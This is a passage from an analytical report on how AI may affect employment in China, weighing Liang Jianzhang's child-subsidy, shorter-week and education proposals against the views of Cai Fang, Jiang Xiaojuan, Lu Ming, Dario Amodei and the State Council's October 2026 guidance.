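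He told Gordon that every 1% of GDP spent on families raises fertility by 0.1 children per woman. In China, 1% of GDP is about 1.4 trillion yuan. Liang estimates that a fertility rate of 1.0 gives about 8 million births a year, so an extra 0.1 means 800,000 births. Each additional birth would therefore cost about 1.75 million yuan. The figure is this high because the state also pays for the children parents would have had anyway. Families spend the money, so it is not lost, but 1.75 million yuan is more than 17 times China's annual GDP per head, and very few people will pay that much tax in a lifetime.

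The plan also assumes that today's babies will have taxable jobs in 2050, although Liang expects AI to replace most human jobs. If he is right, the government will have to collect much more of its revenue from the owners of the machines, and it could do that whether or not people have more children.

### Shorter weeks and fewer exams

Liang also wants people to have more time. In the March column, he asks for flexible hours, remote work and shorter weeks. In a December 2025 column, he calls for "four more and one less", meaning more foreign visitors, more cash payments, more children, more holidays and fewer exams. More visitors and holidays would also benefit Trip.com.

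Shorter weeks could protect jobs directly. If AI lets everyone produce 25% more in a day and the firm's sales do not grow, the same staff can do the same work in a four-day week. But if their pay stays the same, the whole gain goes to the workers, and most firms would rather cut staff. Liang's trial of hybrid work doesn't show whether shorter weeks would protect jobs, because it changed where people worked but not the length of the week.

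Fewer exams would relieve parents, and Liang thinks exam pressure discourages births. His institute's cost report proposes gradually abolishing the entrance exam for senior high school, according to Caixin's June 2026 interview with him. But if graduates stay at university because firms offer few junior posts, abolishing an exam they took at 15 will not bring those posts back. One idea in the 2025 column, using AI's productivity gains to subsidise internship training, would help with first jobs, but Liang has developed it in far less detail than his ideas about child subsidies. Yang wants charities to fund entry-level openings where beginners are free to make mistakes.

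### Why more people, if AI does the work?

Liang answers that invention depends on the number of researchers, which is also the idea behind his campaign for births. The March column adds that large countries such as the United States and China have more data and talent to draw on. It also argues that AI can copy human intellect but lacks biological resilience.

But if AI agents can do research, they count as research input too, and by Liang's reasoning, invention could speed up while the population shrinks. His answer works only if people contribute something AI cannot, such as choosing the problems, and if there are too few people to do it. Even then, births are a slow way to get more innovators. If innovators rise from 2% to 5% of the population, as he expects, China would have 25% more of them than today even with half its present population.

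Acemoglu, Autor and their colleagues found more labour-saving patents in places with lower birth rates, which points the same way. These patents cover a narrower kind of invention than the one Liang fears losing, and they have no bearing on his innovationist belief that handing things on to children is good in itself. But that belief is a reason to want children whatever AI does, so it can't show that AI makes them more necessary.

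### Jobless people without children

A salary for parents pays nothing directly to someone who has lost a job and has no children. The average Chinese woman has her first child more than six years after the usual age for finishing a bachelor's degree, and Liang thinks AI harms careers most during those years.

In October he suggested that young people could start a family first and a career afterwards, provided the state pays most of the cost. He argues that raising children trains empathy, emotional control and the courage to decide under uncertainty, which future careers will need. He gives no evidence that employers value this training. An essay on 虎嗅, *低生育率背后，藏着人类最成功的一次经济革命* (2026), cites a long-run earnings gap of about 20% between men and women caused by having children. Liang rejects the idea that women should leave the workforce and wants men to do more at home, but neither view would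 make an employer more willing to hire a 27-year-old mother with no work experience.

People without children could gain indirectly. Parents would spend the money, and in an economy with idle factories and weak demand, that spending would create jobs in nurseries, shops and elsewhere. Liang and Huang both make this argument, and it is a good one. It applies just as well to giving cash to unemployed graduates, who have lost income and would probably spend the money quickly. Liang has chosen to pay parents because he also wants more births.

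## How Liang compares with more pessimistic Chinese and Western voices

Cai Fang shares Liang's premise that AI can replace most human jobs, but he gives much more thought to what happens to the people who lose them. Cai and the others discussed here were writing or speaking about AI in general, not replying to Liang, so the comparison is this report's own.

### Cai Fang's "terminator"

In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment* (July 2024), Cai contrasted the old "specter" of technological unemployment with AI, which he called a "terminator" that can replace almost all professions. He based this partly on how quickly progress was accelerating. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess 47 years after Turing's 1950 paper, AlphaGo's victories at Go came about 20 years later, and only one year separated ChatGPT from the video generator Sora. Other milestones would give other intervals, but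 AI's improvement since 2024 supports his forecast better than this argument does.

Cai also argued that AI costs so much to build that its makers have to sell it as a way of using less labour. This does not follow, because a firm can use higher productivity to sell more. He made a similar point a year later in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), writing that cutting labour is not the only way to raise productivity.

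The essay also lists five places where displaced workers can go, and Liang has something similar to four of them.

| Where displaced workers go | Cai's reservation | Liang's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled jobs | Usually different people get them, often from a later generation | More innovators |
| Less productive, worse-paid jobs | The quality of work falls | None |
| Services in high demand that resist automation | They cannot expand without limit | Travel |
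| Jobs that new kinds of consumption create | They depend on rising productivity | New experiences, such as guided hikes |
| Activities that society decides to pay for as work | Society must be able to afford it | A salary for parents |

Cai's example of the last category is an unpublished writer, whom a rich enough society could pay and count as employed. Liang's salary for parents works the same way.

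Liang has no equivalent of the second category, in which an office worker ends up in a worse job. Such jobs are plentiful. Guo quotes Yang Zhiming, a former vice minister of human resources, as saying that delivery, ride-hailing, household and similar services employed 85 million people in 2025 and that he expects the number to reach 90 million during the current five-year plan. Probably very few of these workers took these jobs because AI displaced them from earlier ones, but many of the people it displaces could end up there.

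### Whether people get the new work

New work helps people only if they do it better or more cheaply than machines. Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, argue that they soon may not. They adapt Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, which puts all tasks in a line from the simplest to the most advanced. Machines can do the tasks up to a point *I*, and only people can do those from *I* to the newest task, *N*. With *Y* for output and *L* for the number of workers, the wage is

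*W* = (*Y*/*L*)(*N* − *I*).

Automation moves *I* to the right, which takes tasks from people but also raises output. New tasks move *N* to the right. If both points move by the same small distance *d*, the proportional change in wages is

[ln(people's advantage in new tasks) − ln(people's advantage in tasks at *I*)] × *d*.

"Advantage" here means a worker's output divided by a machine's. For new tasks, it is a worker's output on the newest task divided by a machine's output on the oldest one, which the new task replaces. If the advantage is 4 in new tasks and 1.5 at *I*, and both points move by 1% of the range of tasks, wages rise by about 1%.

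Bai and colleagues think that AI which teaches itself will learn new tasks faster than people, and for less than it costs to train people. Both advantages then approach one and their logarithms approach zero, so when automation keeps pace with new tasks, those tasks no longer raise wages. If wages are fixed, the same holds for the number of jobs. Bai and colleagues give the example of telling whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a paper. They expect ChatGPT to take over this task soon, although people had to set the first criteria.

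This result follows almost directly from the assumption, and the three economists do not test it with data. Their equation still reserves the tasks between *I* and *N* for people. If AI can do those tasks too, the outcome could be worse than flat wages. The model is useful mainly because it shows where they disagree with Liang, whose argument depends on people keeping a large advantage in the newest tasks, such as choosing which problems to solve.

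Pan reports that Lu Ming expects people to keep their advantage in services, which Lu calls humanity's last moat. Lu argues that a machine can pay for itself on standard, frequent tasks such as sweeping and carrying, but care for the elderly involves many rare and irregular requests, and every extra ability makes the machine more expensive. If an ability costs 100,000 yuan and lasts five years, it costs about 1.1 yuan per use when used 50 times a day and about 385 yuan per use when used once a week.

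Lu's argument supports jobs in travel better than Liang's does, because it concerns the people who serve travellers rather than the travellers. But it is much weaker when a robot's ability comes from software. If a developer spends 100,000 yuan on a skill and copies it to a million robots, the skill costs 0.1 yuan per robot, and only the cost of the hardware then protects the care worker's job.

The Stanford economist Matthew Jackson told Southern Weekend that "no job is safe forever" (*Matthew Jackson*, 2025). He expects clerical and routine jobs to go first, and jobs that need judgement, communication and teamwork to last longer. His examples of jobs that have already gone include travel agents, whose customers now book online, a change on which Liang built his company.

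Jackson also gives a reason to doubt that empathy and connection ability will stay human specialities. He and his co-authors found GPT-4's behaviour hard to distinguish from a person's, and he says developers can train AI to be cooperative and empathetic. Liang could reply that people want human company because it is human. That is surely true of friends and family, but less clearly so of a hotel receptionist.

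Elon Musk made the boldest forecast, predicting in November 2025 that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years. Lu presented his argument as an answer to this forecast. Liang, by contrast, said in 2017 that robots would need 50 years or more to take over all routine jobs. Work is optional only for people with another income, so whether Musk's future is pleasant depends on who owns the robots.

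### How fast the change comes, and who loses

Cai and Jackson are both fairly hopeful about the long run. In a June 2026 article for the Communist Party newspaper *Study Times*, which Pekingnology translated as *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, Cai says job creation could eventually outpace job destruction. He worries about the years before that, because a firm that replaces a worker profits at once, while the benefits of creating a job often go to society and come later.

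In October 2026 Cai said that the shock did not yet show in macroeconomic data in China or elsewhere, although recruitment data showed early signs of it. Qi reports that he called this a short quiet period in which governments could prepare. Cai also warned that jobs may disappear before productivity rises, because a firm can cut staff at one stage while other stages still slow the whole process. For example, an insurer might dismiss the people who check claims but settle no more claims than before, because each claim still needs a doctor's report.

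If people lost wages before goods became cheap, that would undermine Liang's forecast, which relies on cheap goods to free up money for travel.

Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist and former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, explains why displaced people may then be out of work for long. In a speech reported by Xu (2026) in *江小涓：AI时代新旧岗位再就业接口不畅，应加大救济力度*, she said that when the textile industry shrank, its workers could find similar jobs elsewhere, but AI reduces the same job in every industry at once. A bookkeeper who lost a job at a textile mill could once keep the books for a carmaker, but now both firms can buy the same software. Firms adopt software at different speeds, so some openings will remain for a while. This is still a serious problem for Liang's argument, because displaced office workers would have to learn a quite different trade.

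Nearly everyone agrees that beginners are at risk. Xing Ziqiang says that AI first makes experienced professionals more productive by amplifying what they already know, and that some entry-level work may shrink first. Cai says that older workers who struggle with the technology are also at risk. In their research, Liang, Lazear and Wang treat older workers mainly as holders of the senior posts that the young need, but a 55-year-old clerk holds no such post and may be as exposed as a graduate.

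In the West, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast that AI may replace half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) recalls that forecast and reports his June 2026 policy essay, in which he wrote that large and lasting job losses may be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. On 25 November 2026, Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reported his warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level office jobs within five years. That is a much weaker claim than "half", though "some" may be the reporter's word.

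Amodei has a commercial stake too, since a forecast that AI will replace many workers also promotes AI's capabilities. But commercial interests can also discourage such forecasts. IT之家 cites a *Business Insider* report that AI executives began to talk less about disruption and more about sharing the gains as their companies prepared to go public.

### What the employment figures show

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Despite the headline, McCrory and Amodei, the CEO, could both be right, because McCrory described the present and Amodei described the next five years.

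McCrory's assessment is still far from the larger forecasts. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covers three scenarios from Anthropic for the US job market. In one of them, the losses in the headline happen over four years. If AI has had no significant effect so far, losses on that scale would require a very large acceleration. I would not rule that out, because AI can do much more office work now than it could in 2023, and many firms have barely begun to use it.

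Chinese data are less informative about AI. Cai's estimate of jobs destroyed covers the past decade or so, mostly before chatbots. In his November article, he attributes the rise to industrial change and automation. The estimate does suggest that China was already becoming somewhat less able to replace lost jobs before AI could have had much effect.

The recruitment platform Maimai reports that new AI-related job advertisements rose 789% in the first seven months of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Without the starting number, the increase could be thousands of jobs or millions, and not every advertisement leads to a hire. Xinhua also reports that more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but this could mean using it in one inspection camera or across a whole production line.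 In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a review, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) call for better measures of actual adoption and for research on young and junior workers.

### What governments should do

Cai would protect people whether or not they have children, which fills a gap in Liang's plans. In the *Study Times* article, he suggests raising minimum wages towards living wages and giving every older person an unconditional basic pension. He would also draw on the idea of a universal basic income to make China's minimum living allowance larger and easier to get. He prefers broad benefits because he expects officials to find it increasingly hard to decide who deserves targeted ones. He does not say in the article what these measures would cost. A higher minimum wage could also give employers another reason to automate.

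Cai and Liang disagree less about education than they seem to. Cai wants many more years of free schooling, while Liang complains that long study delays careers and families. But Cai would ideally add the years at age three or four, when children best develop non-cognitive abilities, and this would not delay anyone's first job.

Cai wants the state to build up service industries where demand responds strongly but productivity is low, and to loosen the link there between workers' pay and how much each produces. In Baumol's account, competition for workers raises pay in such services. Cai evidently doesn't trust competition to do this when many people are looking for work, and I think he is right. Xing's proposals are closer to Liang's, since he wants more support for service spending and child-raising, along with better social security for migrant workers. Lu asks for unemployment insurance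 that supports people through the transition.

Bai and colleagues propose shorter statutory hours, which Liang also favours, mainly to give people more time for family life. A shorter week can spread the remaining work over the same staff, but a firm that still needs 40 hours of work in each post may pay overtime instead of hiring. By their cost equations, it hires only if the fixed weekly cost of an extra employee, such as recruitment, training and social insurance, is below

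(*θ* − 1) × *w* × *H*,

where *θ* is the overtime multiple, *w* the hourly wage and *H* the new weekly hours. At 50 yuan an hour, 32 hours and time-and-a-half for overtime, the limit is 800 yuan a week. The three economists therefore want higher overtime rates and lower hiring costs.

They also want hourly pay to rise so that workers' incomes don't fall. But paying 40 hours' wages for 32 hours of work raises the cost of each hour by 25%, which encourages firms to automate. They see this as an advantage because it speeds up innovation, although it also threatens the jobs they want to save.

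They are sceptical of taxing AI because investment would move to countries without the tax. Jiang wants China to explore a tax or compensation fee for AI substitution and a better balance between taxes on capital and labour. Exporters might well move investment abroad, but a bank that serves Chinese customers is less likely to. A harder problem is deciding what to tax, since a fee for each dismissed worker would miss firms that stop hiring juniors.

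Amodei supports wage insurance for people whom AI pushes into worse-paid jobs and tax credits for firms that keep their staff. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would have governments pay a basic income, funded by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. Bai and colleagues object that a basic income is expensive and could deprive people of their place in production. The second objection is close to Liang's view that life without work is less meaningful.

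China's official position is more cautious than most of these proposals. 第一财经's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) prints the full text of the guidance from the General Office of the State Council, dated 16 October 2026. The guidance gives priority to AI in dangerous jobs and in those short of workers, and urges care over the scale and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. When officials review certain projects that are likely to cause large job losses, they must also assess the risk to employment. The guidance promotes spending on "experiences" to create more service jobs, much as Liang does, but it contains no AI tax, basic income, shorter working week or salary for parents.

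Many of the measures in China's guidance only encourage firms to act. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) quotes Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state planning institute, who wants regulation of job losses that bring no matching benefit to society. The guidance instead encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. That could help a bookkeeper whose employer is about to install new software, but a graduate who hasn't found work would get no warning. The guidance does offer young people training in AI.
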